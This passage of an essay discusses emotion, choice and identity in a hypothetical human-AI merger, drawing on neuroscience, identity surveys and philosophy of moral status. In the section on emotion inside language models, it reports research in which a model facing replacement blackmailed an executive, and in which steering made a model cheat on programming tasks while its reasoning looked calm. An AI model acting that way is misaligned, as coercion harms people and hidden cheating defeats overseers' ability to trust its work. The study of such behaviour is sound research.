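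Maia and McClelland also found other explanations for the rest of the evidence. Players may sweat in response to risk rather than to bad decks, because when other researchers gave the good decks larger wins and losses, players sweated more before choosing from them. And the patients may have trouble dropping a habit that used to win them money. Deck B pays out nine times before its first loss, of $1,250, so it looks excellent at first. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients played about as well as healthy people.

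Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that somatic markers need not be unconscious, and that they can help players who already know which decks are bad. Several patients had worked this out and kept choosing from the bad decks anyway. Something must connect knowledge to action, and they think it is emotion. They add that dropping a habit takes a "stop" signal, which they also count as a marker. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, since almost any signal that changes behaviour could then qualify. The patients' failure to act on what they knew is a better argument, but Maia and McClelland point out that damage anywhere between knowledge and action could cause it.

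The game has also turned out to be a poor test of foresight. *Immediate gain is long-term loss* describes a growing number of studies in which healthy players like deck B as well, presumably because its losses are rare.

Recent work has most strongly challenged the role of the body. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, cite a 2019 meta-analysis that found a small to moderate link between sweating in anticipation and playing well. They note that even supporters of the hypothesis consider the evidence for the body loop its weakest point. They also reanalysed 4,900 choices by 49 healthy players. When a player's skin response before a card was one standard deviation above that player's own average, the odds of picking a bad deck rose by 14 per cent, though only for roughly the first 30 cards.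 A warning signal should lower those odds, at least once the player has learned something, so the skin response looks more like a reaction to risk than a signal that steers the player away from it.

Other findings are also mixed. In *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, losses produced the stronger skin response in one experiment and gains did in the next. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* entirely rejects the idea that emotion guides decisions by way of the body. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* is more favorable, and presents emotion as coming before explicit knowledge and helping to build it.

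The original observation still stands. People with this kind of brain damage can keep their intellect and yet make bad decisions. Their dulled emotions are plausibly part of the reason, but how large a part is unclear because the injury may have other effects too.

Losing emotion does not make every decision worse. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that these patients do better than healthy people on some tasks. Damasio's book describes a patient who drove calmly over an icy road where other drivers panicked, braked and skidded. The next day he spent most of half an hour weighing two possible dates for an appointment. On the ice he followed the correct procedure, but there was no procedure for choosing between two equally good dates.

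### Wanting and liking

Even if people need emotion to choose well, they may not need pleasure to be motivated. Wanting something and enjoying it usually go together, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued since the 1990s that different brain systems handle them. He and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. The rats no longer wanted food and would have starved without help, yet they still licked their lips when they tasted sugar, a sign that they liked it. Many people with addictions have the opposite problem and strongly crave a drug they have stopped enjoying.

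In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers draws on this research to argue that motivation doesn't require affect. If wanting can occur without liking, he sees no reason in principle why a being couldn't have wants without any capacity for affect. He calls a conscious being of this kind a *philosophical Vulcan*, after the largely unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*.

The research supports him only up to a point. A person who craves a drug she no longer enjoys probably enjoyed it once, and that may be how the craving began. Someone who lost the capacity for pleasure when she merged with an AI might therefore keep her existing wants but find it hard to form new ones. Berridge also uses "wanting" to mean a pull towards a reward, which can be strong even when a person thinks the reward is worthless. A Vulcan who devoted its life to science would need something more like a conviction.

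### Whether a judgement can move anyone

Immanuel Kant doubted that conviction would be enough to make someone act. In his lectures on metaphysics, he imagined rational beings with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure. No matter how much extra understanding they had, they would know about every object without being moved by any of them, because "everything would be the same to them". A critic of merging might predict something close to this for a human who gained superintelligence and lost her feelings.

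Chalmers replies that people do many dull things that bring them no pleasure. He separates desires based on feeling, such as wanting good food because you will enjoy it, from desires based on judgement. A Vulcan could judge that advancing science is important and go to the laboratory for that reason.

The philosopher Declan Smithies thinks that a being without affect would have nothing to justify its actions. He borrows Warren Quinn's character Radioman, who turns on every radio he sees. Radioman doesn't want to hear the news or enjoy turning the radios on. He just has an urge, which doesn't seem to give him any good reason to act. Chalmers answers that a Vulcan, his example of a being without affect, is different because it believes its goals matter. Smithies objects that this belief needs justification too, and can only pass on the justification it has. Chalmers points out that beliefs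 about mathematics face the same regress, and philosophers have several standard ways of dealing with it there.

Chalmers seems right that a Vulcan could act. A being that ranks its goals and pursues the most important one is not indifferent in the way Kant described. It is less clear how a mind that had never felt anything could tell what was important. It might have trouble seeing why pain is bad, for example. A woman who lost her feelings in a merger would have less trouble, because she would remember that pain had been bad.

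The patients pose problems for both sides. Elliot could judge which options were sensible and still fail to choose, which counts against the view that judgement alone is enough. But the card players weren't indifferent either. They kept chasing the $100 wins, and they still reacted when they lost money, so none of them was a Vulcan. Chalmers's nearest human example is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness. She has plenty of good feelings, however, so she fits at most half the description of a Vulcan. He knows of no human being who lacks both good and bad feelings.

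### Emotion inside language models

AI agents already rank options and pursue goals, and nobody has shown that they feel anything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave five language models a reworded version of the Iowa card game with new payoffs. All five scored higher and chose more consistently than a group of 120 people, and most learned faster. These models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have long overtaken them. Damasio thought that human players had to sense which decks were risky because they couldn't do the sums. His group asked volunteers with superior memories to keep track aloud, and even they couldn't give the net result for each deck. Hunches are much less necessary for a machine that can keep a record of every card.

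An AI may still have something like emotion inside it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity on those stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted what the emotions had in common. The result was a "vector", a pattern they could measure in other situations or strengthen artificially ("steering"). When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector was stronger at more dangerous doses.

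The vectors also affected what the model preferred. Sofroniew and colleagues made it choose between pairs of activities drawn from a list of 64, and scored each activity with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the usual Elo formula, the chance of choosing an activity that had been an even match for its rival becomes:

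1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−212/400)) ≈ 0.77, or 77 per cent

A signal that influences a choice by marking an option as good or bad has much of what Damasio meant by a marker, but it doesn't involve the body.

Steering also changed more serious behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out about an executive's affair. It used blackmail 22 per cent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72 per cent when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they did the reverse. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) adds that weakening the "nervous" vector also led to more blackmail, as though the model had lost some hesitation. Strengthening "desperate" also made the model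 cheat more on programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm.

Other studies have found similar patterns. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports emotion representations that stay consistent across languages, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reproduced some of Anthropic's findings in two models that anyone can download. Sun, Li and colleagues found in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) that steering emotions changed how models reasoned and how agents handled multi-step tasks. Some emotions made the models both more capable and safer, though stronger steering didn't always have a stronger effect.

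*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) describes an attempt to build a somatic marker into a very small model, which had to avoid a path that had harmed earlier travellers. With only the knowledge that the path was bad, the model did no better than chance, much like the patients who knew which decks were bad and kept choosing them. An emotional signal without that knowledge didn't help either, because the model had nothing to attach it to. The model was so small that its biases towards certain colours and positions kept interfering with its choices, so the resemblance to the patients may be superficial.

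Goldenberg and Gross deny that any of this is emotion. When a person is afraid, her attention narrows, she decides faster, and these changes last until the danger has passed. Claude's vectors change what it writes without reorganising how it processes information, so Goldenberg and Gross regard them as learned concepts of emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that Claude feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state in its activity.

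These are good reasons not to equate the vectors with human emotion. But at least some AI systems already have internal signals that serve some of the functions of emotion, so the poorer-copy argument now looks too simple in assuming that humans have emotion and the AI may lack it. If human emotion adds anything, it is more likely to be the feeling itself, or the particular life that shaped it.

### Whose choices they would be

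A merged mind without human emotion therefore needn't be stuck like Elliot, because the AI could narrow the options and rank them. Suppose the woman with the job offers is down to two. One is in a distant city and scores 9 out of 10 for pay but 2 for being near her sister. The other is local and scores 5 for pay and 9 for being near her sister. Her decision depends on how much weight each consideration gets:

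| Weight on pay | Weight on her sister | Distant job | Local job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 7.6 | 5.8 |

The AI can do this arithmetic instantly, but the arithmetic doesn't determine how much her sister should count. If the AI uses its own weights, the choice is the AI's, even if the woman goes along with it. The AI could use the emotional signals it already has, but Anthropic thinks its model inherited those from a vast amount of text, mostly by human writers, whereas Damasio's markers come from one person's own successes and mistakes. The AI's signals might work well enough without being hers.

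The AI could instead learn the weights from her past choices. At first it would choose much as she would have. But people's feelings also revise their priorities. If her sister fell ill, worry might make being nearby matter far more than before, and her past choices wouldn't reflect that. The AI would have to predict how she would have felt and adjust the weights to match. This would be a kind of "as if" loop, with the AI imitating her emotions rather than her brain imitating her body.

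If the predictions were accurate, there would be a good case for calling the choices hers. The woman could still meet Facal's condition that a person must endorse the decisions a machine helps her make. She could judge that her sister mattered without feeling anything for her, and approve the weights for that reason, as a Vulcan might.

However, her judgement might change. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of how such patients respond to moral problems. People with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, a disease that blunts emotion early on, leaned towards utilitarian answers, such as harming one person to save several. People with Alzheimer's disease usually kept their aversion to causing harm even as their thinking declined. Frontotemporal dementia damages more than emotion, so the comparison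 is rough, but it suggests that losing emotion can change what people think is right as well as how well they decide.

After the merger, the woman might therefore look at her old weights and no longer see why her sister should count for so much. If the AI kept using them anyway, it would be overruling her based on preferences she no longer held. It could adopt her new weights instead, but then it would be following preferences she had acquired through the merger.

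## Emotion, moral character and being recognisably the same person

The woman's sister might notice the change first and say the woman was no longer herself. Families say this about people with brain damage too. In 1848 an iron rod shot through the head of Phineas Gage, a mild-mannered and responsible railway worker. He survived but became impulsive and foul-tempered, and people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage".

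Researchers have tried to work out which mental changes lead people to say someone is no longer the same person. Changes in moral character seem to matter more than memory loss or low mood. It is less clear how much moral character would survive if a merger with AI removed emotion.

### Jim's new brain

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant in Chicago in 2049. Jim has a car accident, and doctors replace the damaged parts of his brain with new tissue. Each participant read one version of what happened next and rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

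| What Jim lost | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| All memories from before the accident | 3.7 |
| All desires | 3.7 |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 |

The Jim without a conscience could no longer judge right from wrong or be "moved by the suffering of others". The first is a failure of judgement and the second is at least partly a loss of feeling, but the experiment can't show which bothered people more.

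In a second experiment, which comes closer to separating them, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently remove one trait. They rated how much each pill would change the person who took it, from 0 per cent (the same person as before) to 100 per cent (completely different). Moral traits averaged 61 per cent, other personality traits 52, desires 40, memories 39 and perception 38. Removing empathy for other people's suffering scored 64 per cent, removing anxiety 54 and removing the enjoyment of a favourite food 28.

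The scores for memory varied just as widely. Losing traumatic memories scored 66 per cent, while losing memories of commuting to work scored 22. Strohminger and Nichols think people care most about whatever affects relationships. That would also explain why being unable to recognise loved ones scored 69 per cent and celebrities only 19.

Moral traits also mattered most in the other three experiments, which involved a soul moving to a new body, reincarnation, and meeting an old friend after 40 years. Participants thought that becoming cruel would change the friend's true self by 71 per cent, while becoming better at planning ahead would change it by 39 per cent. This is mildly encouraging for people who want to improve their minds, but participants weren't asked about a friend who had become vastly more intelligent.

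Morality may not be as special as these results suggest. In most of the experiments, each person compared dozens of changes side by side. *The Aesthetic Self* describes studies in which each participant considered only one change, and a change of taste in music or art could affect judgments of identity in a similar way to a moral change. But participants also considered only one change in Jim's case, and morality still mattered more than memory.

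### What relatives of patients said

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then turned from imaginary patients to real ones. Through online support groups, they recruited 248 people, three-quarters of whom were the patient's spouse or partner. The patients had one of three diseases:

- 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which in its behavioural form can make people dishonest, tactless and indifferent to others.
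- 114 had Alzheimer's disease, which is best known for destroying memory.
- 58 had ALS, which mainly affects movement and served as a comparison.

The relatives rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and on 15 traits with little connection to morality, such as curiosity, humour and energy. They then answered four questions about whether the patient still seemed to be the same person.

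| Question | Scale | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? | 1 to 5 | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? | 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| How deep are the changes? | 0 to 100 | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? | 1 to 4 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |

On every question, relatives' answers showed the most damage from frontotemporal dementia and the least from ALS. Severity doesn't explain the difference, because relatives thought all three diseases interfered with everyday life about equally. But even the frontotemporal averages lie near the middle of most scales, so the typical relative was not saying that the person had gone.

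Strohminger and Nichols used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each symptom while holding the others fixed. Moral change had a beta of 0.73. If two patients were alike in everything else the model included, the one with one standard deviation more moral change would score 0.73 standard deviations higher on identity change. Loss of language had a beta of 0.15. Memory loss, depression, difficulty with movement and non-moral personality change had no measurable effect.

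Patients who had changed morally also had worse relationships with their relatives, and in the model this was entirely because they no longer seemed like themselves. The reverse is also possible. A husband may seem like a stranger because the marriage has deteriorated. A model with that order fitted the data less well, but a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first.

A smaller study partly supports this. Lewis and Riley (2021), in *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced...*, surveyed 35 people who lived with and cared for a partner with dementia. Those whose partners behaved in difficult ways were more likely to feel that the old relationship had ended, whereas memory loss and depression made no clear difference. But the partner's need for help with everyday tasks also mattered, and moral character doesn't explain that.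 A wife who has to wash and dress her husband may start to feel like his nurse, even if he is still kind.

### Blunted feeling and lost concern

The results for all 248 patients provide little evidence about emotion, because depression was the only emotional symptom in that model. Strohminger and Nichols also built separate models for the two dementias.

For frontotemporal dementia, the researchers measured moral change by four symptoms: antisocial behaviour, apathy, reduced empathy and loss of inhibition. Together these had a beta of 0.80, and nothing else had a significant effect. Reduced empathy was the symptom most closely tied to the group. The researchers left out blunted emotion because it was too strongly correlated with the four symptoms for the model to separate their effects. The study therefore can't show whether loss of feeling matters separately from moral change in the disease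 where that loss is most typical.

The Alzheimer's model did include blunted emotion, but its beta was only 0.02. Depression and agitation had no significant effect either, while moral change had the largest beta, at just over 0.5. Memory loss had the second largest, at 0.28. That wasn't statistically significant, but 114 patients is a small sample for ten predictors, so memory may matter more than the headline result suggests.

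The researchers say their findings count against theories that base identity on "dispositional emotion", a person's settled tendencies to feel, for example, cheerful or anxious. That seems fair for moods, since a man's family would probably still recognise him if a merger took away only his gloom or his high spirits. But compassion and gratitude were among the moral traits that mattered, and empathy was among the moral symptoms. A merger that removed every feeling would also remove the felt part of these.

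The near-zero beta for blunted emotion shows only that, among patients whose moral character had changed equally, those with flatter emotions seemed no less themselves. Emotional loss could still make people seem much less themselves by changing how they treat others. Suppose Alzheimer's disease dulls a father's feeling for his children, and he stops asking how they are. His daughter rates him lower for compassion, and this counts as moral change in the model.

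The review by Capitani and colleagues of moral decisions in brain disease suggests that this often happens in frontotemporal dementia, the subject of 12 of its 17 studies. Patients usually still know the rules. In one study, 26 patients knew moral norms as well as healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease did, and could judge cases at a distance, but had trouble with quick, emotional judgements. In another, ten patients were more willing than the comparison groups to harm someone in person. They showed less physical arousal as they decided and expressed less discomfort.

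Sometimes a person's feelings about moral choices change even though the choices themselves stay the same. In a third study, 26 patients chose much as other people did in hard moral cases, but about 60 per cent of the patients felt "extremely good" about their choices afterwards. A wife could find that reaction disturbing in her husband even if she agreed with all his decisions.

The review's findings also match the relatives' answers. ALS mostly leaves moral reasoning intact unless it spreads to the frontal and temporal parts of the brain, and Alzheimer's disease usually spares the aversion to harm. People with either disease seemed more like themselves to their families than people with frontotemporal dementia did.

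This evidence doesn't prove that removing emotion alone would remove moral concern, because frontotemporal dementia damages more than emotion. There are also exceptions. The review includes a 58-year-old man, Mr U, who had lost much of his empathy but reasoned like an impartial altruist. In a study of seven other patients, the utilitarian answers seemed to come from kindness rather than coldness. Someone who lost all emotion would probably change morally, but the evidence doesn't show that they would become callous.

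### Whether people mean a different individual

A wife who says her husband is a different person may not mean it literally. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue that these studies measure similarity, not numerical identity. A man who loses his conscience is very unlike his old self, but he still has the same name, debts and date of birth. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* gives the example of Phineas Gage going to the bank after his accident. No clerk would refuse him a withdrawal on the ground that he wasn't Gage.

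The question is hard to test in English because "the same person" can mean either the same individual or someone who hasn't changed. Lithuanian has a separate phrase for each meaning, and Lithuanian speakers who can choose between them say that someone whose morals have changed is transformed but still the same individual. This finding strongly supports Starmans and Bloom.

Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, looked for practical signs that people who say someone is "not the same person" mean more than that she is less like her old self. People have special duties to their own mother because of who she is, and they keep those duties when she dyes her hair. The duties should also remain if losing her conscience only makes her less like her old self, so if people think the duties weaken, they may be treating her as someone else.

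In the experiment, 290 Americans imagined a mad scientist swapping the brain of someone close to them with a stranger's. In one version, both patients think and act as they did before. In another, they lose their memories. In the third, they lose their consciences, so that they no longer care about the people they used to care about and show no emotion when the scientist threatens to torture them. Later both patients fall ill, and participants chose which one should get the only available medicine. In a second study, 288 people instead chose which patient they would take home and look after.

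| Answer | No mental change | Lost memories | Lost conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: neither patient is my loved one | 18% | 32% | 40% |
| Study 1: save neither patient | 7% | 5% | 23% |
| Study 2: neither patient is my loved one | 26% | 31% | 33% |
| Study 2: care for neither patient | 16% | 28% | 32% |

The first study went roughly as expected. Losing a conscience weakened people's sense that the patient was their loved one more than losing memories did, and made them less willing to save anyone. In the second study, people's judgments of who the patient was did not differ significantly between the three versions, and losing memories weakened the duty to provide care about as much as losing a conscience did. Everett and colleagues could not explain why the second study did not go as expected. They conclude that people think about both similarity and identity, and they doubt that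 the two can be fully separated.

Even the first study is weak evidence about numerical identity. Someone could refuse to save a man who would watch unmoved as his family was tortured, and still know who he was. People cut off brothers who have treated them badly, but they don't think the brothers have been replaced. Duties to relatives seem to depend partly on how the relatives behave, so a weaker duty needn't mean a different individual.

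People also give different answers when money depends on picking the right individual. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, told 1,525 participants about accidents that split one person into two. They had to divide compensation or settle an inheritance, and then say which of the two was the original. Most relied on memory, personality and general psychology, though moral character was not a separate option. Many said that both were the original, which numerical identity rules out, so everyday judgements are a poor guide to numerical identity in such cases.

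The studies are more useful as evidence about what people value in someone's survival. They suggest that some of the psychological connections Parfit describes matter much more than others, at least to other people. A woman who kept 90 per cent of her original features after merging with an AI would seem much less like herself if the lost 10 per cent included her concern for others than if it included her memories of commuting.

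Wagner (2022), in *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, warns that a relative's view of a patient can't stand in for the patient's own experience. People with dementia often don't realise they are ill, so a man may feel entirely himself while his wife thinks she is living with a stranger. Moral values still seem to matter when people judge whether they themselves are the same person, but Strohminger and Nichols, citing Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2015), suggest that the effect may be weaker than when they judge others.

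Wagner also distrusts stories about brain transplants, because people formed their idea of a person in a world where such things don't happen. This is a fair objection to the story of Jim and the mad scientist, though it doesn't affect the survey of relatives. But a merger would be as strange as the stories, so anyone who accepts the objection should be cautious about predicting how people would judge a merger.

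### Changes for the better

LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity* describes an experiment with two versions of Phineas Gage's story. In the familiar version the accident makes him worse, and in the other it makes him better. Participants who read that he had improved were more inclined to say he was still the same person. The question was unusually explicit, asking participants to judge a disagreement between two characters about whether the man after the accident was the same person with some differences.

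In *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018) argue, against Starmans and Bloom, that people judge more than similarity when they say whether someone is still the same person. Bob might go from being generous to robbing shops and kicking dogs, or the reverse. He changes by the same amount either way, so people judging only similarity should give the same answer in both cases. Instead, they tend to say that the improved Bob has found himself and that the corrupted Bob is no longer there. De Freitas and colleagues think people see a good true self inside everyone and regard a person who loses it as gone.

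Starmans and Bloom accept the pattern and most of the explanation. If people believe that Bob was good deep down all along, they will see his improvement as the smaller change, so similarity can still explain the pattern. Starmans and Bloom point out that nobody thinks a person has died when he turns evil. They seem to be right, although both sides agree that severe dementia might end a person's existence while the body lives on.

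People would therefore judge the loss of emotion in a merger by more than its size. A merger that ended a man's violent rages might make his family feel that they had him back. Moral enhancement through an AI could even make someone seem more authentic than before, if other people approved of the result.

A merger would also be voluntary, unlike Phineas Gage's brain injury. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* mentions Jennifer Rowe's suggestion that people might more readily accept Gage as the same person after the injury if he consciously embraced the changes. That is a guess, and his approval might not reassure his family if they thought the injury had caused it.

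### The merged woman and her family

Suppose the woman's merger removed all her feelings but left her memories, beliefs and abilities intact. Her family would probably get used to her having no moods, but would find it much harder if she stopped caring how they were. In *Unraveling impaired awareness*, someone caring for a man with Korsakoff's syndrome, known mainly for its effect on memory, complained about his lost empathy instead: "He wouldn't really ask how we are doing."

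The merged woman could still ring her sister on the night before an operation and ask about it. Frontotemporal dementia takes away self-control along with concern, but an AI could strengthen her self-control and remind her to call. Honesty, fairness and keeping promises don't obviously require feeling. Compassion does, as people usually understand it, but relatives can rate only the behaviour they see. The findings suggest that if she behaved as warmly and reliably as before, her family would go on treating her as the same woman, whether or not she felt anything.

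Her honesty might undermine this, because if her sister asked whether she had been worried about the operation, she would truthfully say no. She would then resemble the patients in the mad scientist story who no longer cared about the people close to them, though she would still know right from wrong. In the first study, about half of the participants still picked the patient with their loved one's brain as the real one, and 40 per cent said neither was. Her family might be similarly divided.

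She might also become kinder to strangers and less attached to her family. Like Mr U, she could reason as an impartial altruist and see no special reason to put her sister before a stranger. If she gave her savings to famine relief when her sister needed help with a hospital bill, an outsider might think the merger had made her a better person. People find it easier to see someone as the same after an improvement. Her sister would be more likely to say that she had lost her. None of these experiments tested how people judge a change that is better for the world but worse for the family.

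## Whether a being without feeling would still be a person and still matter

When the woman's sister says she has lost her, the sister may only mean that the woman has changed. A critic of merging can make the stronger claim that a mind without emotion isn't a person, so there is nobody left to recognise.

The merger could leave the woman a philosophical Vulcan, who still sees, hears and thinks consciously but has no affect. Or the parts that replaced her brain might not support consciousness, which would make the result a zombie. Suppose both beings reason equally well, have the woman's memories and plans, and ring her sister the night before an operation. Both would truthfully say they feel no worry, and nobody could tell them apart from the outside.

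### Persons without feelings

If a person is a self-aware being that can reason, the merged Vulcan is clearly a person. She knows who she is, remembers the merger and makes plans for next year. The merged zombie is harder to classify. It accurately tracks its own states, which may be all that self-awareness requires, but it isn't conscious of them.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, defend a definition of a person that even the zombie might meet. They take it from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that two "moral powers" make someone a full and equal member of society: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that neither power requires sentience, which means conscious experience and usually the ability to feel good or bad. To people who think suffering is what matters most, they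 reply that treating a person as merely something that feels would seriously wrong her, and that human dignity rests on abilities people don't share with shrimp.

They doubt that current AI systems have these powers, partly because a person must have them over a whole life, not just for a few minutes. The woman had both for decades before she merged, so she would only need to keep them.

Rawls designed his definition so that citizens who disagree about minds and souls could still agree on who has political rights. It can't show that a being with no experience has everything important. But anyone who argues directly from "no emotion" to "not a person" has to include emotion in the definition of a person, which assumes what they want to prove. They may instead mean that such a being wouldn't matter for its own sake, which is a claim about moral status.

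### Chalmers's trolleys

Chalmers tests that claim with a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill whoever is on one of two tracks. He distinguishes full from partial moral status. A being has full moral status if it matters as much as ordinary humans do and in the same way, and partial moral status if it matters for its own sake to any extent.

He starts with zombies. If one conscious human is on one track and five zombies are on the other, he would save the human. He is much less sure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies. In practice he would save the zombies, because he might be wrong about them. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that each zombie matters as much as a chicken. The expected importance of 1,000 zombies is then:

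1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 chicken

A planet of them would count for far more.

His judgements about Vulcans are firmer. He thinks it would be wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one human, and "monstrous" to kill even one to save an hour's travel. In a choice between one Vulcan and one human, he allows that the human's prospect of a joyful life might make a difference. He concludes that affect isn't necessary even for full moral status. He tentatively suggests that any consciousness gives a being partial status and that conscious thought gives it full status. On that view the merged Vulcan would matter about as much as the woman did before merging, while the merged zombie probably wouldn't matter at all.

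Intuitions about imaginary beings are weak evidence, so Chalmers adds an argument about people with a very narrow emotional range. Imagine a man whose best days are barely pleasant and whose worst are barely unpleasant. There are two things to say about him:

- He matters about as much as anyone else. Then it is hard to see how losing his last trace of feeling could make such an enormous moral difference.
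- He matters only a fraction as much. Then real people with muted emotions matter less than people with strong ones, which Chalmers finds monstrous.

Chalmers is right about the second option, but the first is easier to defend than he suggests. Someone with a faint interest in chess has a reason to play, while someone with no interest may have none. Similarly, a critic can say that a being needs feelings to have anything at stake, and that even faint ones are enough. Reasoning like Chalmers's would also cause trouble for his own view, because a being with only the faintest conscious thought seems very close to a zombie. His argument works against the view that people matter in proportion to how much they feel, but it doesn't rule out the view that a being must feel something to matter.

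Vulcans may also be impossible. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) raises the possibility that consciousness always involves good or bad feeling, in which case a merger that removed all feeling would remove consciousness too. Chalmers replies that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem neutral. That makes Vulcans plausible, though neutral moments in a mind that has feelings don't prove that a mind could have only neutral moments.

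Chalmers says that he "would certainly not choose to undergo Vulcanization", because a Vulcan's experience is so impoverished. This is consistent with his view that Vulcans have full moral status, since whether a being matters is a separate question from how good its life is to live. Someone who dreads going blind needn't think that blind people matter less. So the woman could refuse to merge because she would lose too much, and still insist that anyone who did merge deserved the same protection as before.

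He also thinks things could go well or badly for a Vulcan. He rejects the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse, citing Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people any experiences they like. Two people could have identical experiences, but one might be worse off because hers were an illusion. If knowledge, friendship or getting what one wants can be good for someone apart from how they feel, the merged Vulcan could still have some of them.

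### Smithies's case against Vulcans

Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, argues that a being has moral status only if it can feel pleasure or displeasure. He thinks people who sympathise with Vulcans, who can feel neither, often imagine them wrongly. For example, they may picture Mr Spock from *Star Trek*, who does feel a little. Unlike a Vulcan, an injured motorcyclist whose anaesthetic has numbed all his senses can still be pleased that he survived.

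Smithies also thinks the trolley cases confuse two ways of mattering. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to shorten a drive to work, but a rainforest has no welfare of its own. It matters because of its effects on beings that do, and the same could be true of Vulcans. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, replies that killing Vulcans for a trivial reason still seems wrong even if we suppose that nobody with feelings values them, and Chalmers argues similarly. This answers the comparison with rainforests, but Smithies suspects that such intuitions come from how closely Vulcans resemble human beings.

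To remove the resemblance, Smithies imagines the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor. It can see something red and think "That is red", but it can't act, and it doesn't care whether it sees red things or goes on existing. Smithies can't see what would make its life better or worse. The Blob is conscious but has no affect, so it is a Vulcan by definition. Chalmers is unsure about a creature that only senses brightness, but he thinks a Blob that consciously thinks does have moral status. People who care about a Vulcan scientist but not about the Blob may be responding more to the scientist's plans than to her consciousness.

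Smithies's main argument doesn't depend on the Blob. He thinks that zombies lack moral status, as Chalmers is inclined to think too, and he asks what could explain it. His explanation goes like this:

1. A being has moral status only if things can be good or bad for it.
2. Things can be good or bad for a being only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it good reasons to act.
3. Such attitudes give it good reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure in what it wants.
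4. Zombies can't feel pleasure, so they have no moral status.
5. Vulcans can't feel pleasure either, so they have no moral status.

The second step comes from the philosopher Peter Railton's idea that what is good for someone must be able to engage them. It would be strange to insist that opera was good for a man if it would not engage him however well he understood it.

The third step rests on an affective theory of desire, which holds that to want a beer for its own sake is to be disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of drinking it. A man might walk a long way in the hot sun to buy one. The walk itself doesn't appeal to him, but his pleasure at the thought of the beer makes the walk reasonable. Smithies denies that this makes everyone selfish, because parents who feel pleasure at the thought of their children doing well can still act for their children's sake.

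The main alternative is the motivational theory, which says that wanting something is being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about. On this theory Vulcans have desires, but so do zombies, because they act in the same ways. This is a serious problem for Chalmers. If plans and goals give the merged Vulcan moral status, then the merged zombie has moral status too, because it also has plans and goals. But the Blob has moral status if consciousness alone is enough for it.

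Chalmers can answer that the combination matters. He thinks that a conscious being's goals matter because things can be meaningful only to a conscious being. Smithies thinks this kind of answer just restates what needs explaining. That may be so, but his own explanation also has to stop somewhere, and it stops at pleasure. He thinks that pleasure can justify an action without further support, and that a Vulcan's belief that its goals matter can't. Mogensen objects that intuition, perception or other people's testimony might support such a belief just as well.

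Step 3 looks especially doubtful for someone who used to have feelings. The merged Vulcan remembers enjoying her sister's company for years and has good evidence that it was worth having. She seems to have a reason to keep in touch, even if the thought of a visit no longer pleases her. It is less clear how the visit would benefit her.

### Stuck at zero

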